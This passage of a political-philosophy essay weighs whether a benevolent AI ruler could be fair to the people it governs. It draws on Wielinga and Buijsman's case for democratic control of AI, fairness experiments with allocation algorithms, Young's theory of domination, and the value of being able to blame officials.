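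The complaint is weaker if the residents chose the ruler themselves. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party is using her own judgment, even though she is limiting her later choices. But she expects the keys back in the morning, while the residents would never get their power back, and their grandchildren would not have agreed to give it up. Sharp points out that slaves who vote for their next master do little to reduce their servitude.

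### From being heard to having control

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) use the psychological findings to argue for democratic control of AI. Many advocates say such control would produce better systems. Wielinga and Buijsman object that this argument leaves democracy open to challenge whenever another arrangement would produce better results, and they want a reason that does not depend on results.

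Wielinga and Buijsman offer two arguments. The first starts from studies showing that people care about being heard and about whether an authority is willing to consider their needs. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that people affected by an AI system should have a voice in how it is developed and used, and that those in charge must take this voice seriously.

Wielinga and Buijsman cite the 1990 experiment, but it gives their first argument less support than they need, because a ruler could use it to justify hearings without giving anyone control. The findings also concern only perceived fairness. Wielinga and Buijsman write that people's inclusion matters, rather than their effect on the outcome, and an AI ruler might quote this in its own defence. But they also say that it is unfair to ask people to participate when their participation cannot be effective. They are concerned with people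 who give up their time and knowledge and get nothing back, as the woman would if she lost a day's pay to attend a hearing that could not help her.

A 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Wielinga and Buijsman describe, is a bigger problem for the case for an AI ruler. An algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how it worked did not make people think it was fairer. They did think it was fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and overrule the algorithm, although 80% of the groups changed nothing.

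This looks like evidence that people value decision control even when they don't use it, but Wielinga and Buijsman suggest that people valued the discussion and the chance to see that no better division was available. They admit that people may instead have discovered that the algorithm's answer was best. If either explanation is right, the housing system could get the same benefit by letting tenants explore other allocations without letting them adopt one. An experiment could test this by giving some groups the power to change the result and others only the chance to explore alternatives.

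Their second argument relies on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when institutions prevent them from taking part in deciding what they do or the conditions in which they do it. Young had human rulers in mind and described domination as something persons or groups do. But her emphasis on institutions makes her idea easier than Pettit's to extend to a machine without a will. The housing system determines where the woman lives, and no institution gives her a part in that decision, whether or not the machine has anything like an intention. For Young, the opposite of domination is thorough democracy, so giving the woman a better hearing would not be enough. This argument supports democratic control much more directly than the psychological findings do, but only for those who accept Young's account of justice.

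### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram end by doubting whether their case for automation is complete. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. Theories about avoiding domination and hierarchy have trouble explaining this unease, because they mostly concern relationships that people should be free of. Perhaps a good society also needs valuable relationships between those who hold power and those who live under it.

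They suggest that one such relationship involves mutual judgment. A judge evaluates a defendant, but the defendant can also blame or resent the judge, and the judge can feel that blame or resentment. In a caste system, people at the bottom may not reproach those at the top. Being open to blame makes officials vulnerable to the people they rule and gives those people some influence over how they are treated. People can criticize a machine, but it makes little sense to resent something that has no will. They could blame the designer, who might fairly say that nobody could have foreseen a particular decision by the machine.

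Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters. A marriage would lack something essential if neither partner's reproach could hurt the other, but they concede that a society is not like a marriage, and being able to complain may be enough. Many human officials are also well protected from the people they refuse. The woman might never meet the official who turned her down, and a clerk who had no discretion would not deserve her anger.

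People could properly blame an AI with a will and feelings. But its will would also enable it to dominate people, so it would lose the advantage that Sparks and Jayaram claim for automation. The benevolent AI ruler also could not offer everything they value in this relationship, because part of the point of blaming officials is to change what they do. The woman could tell the system that it had failed her son, and it might be truly sorry, but she could not get it to reconsider.
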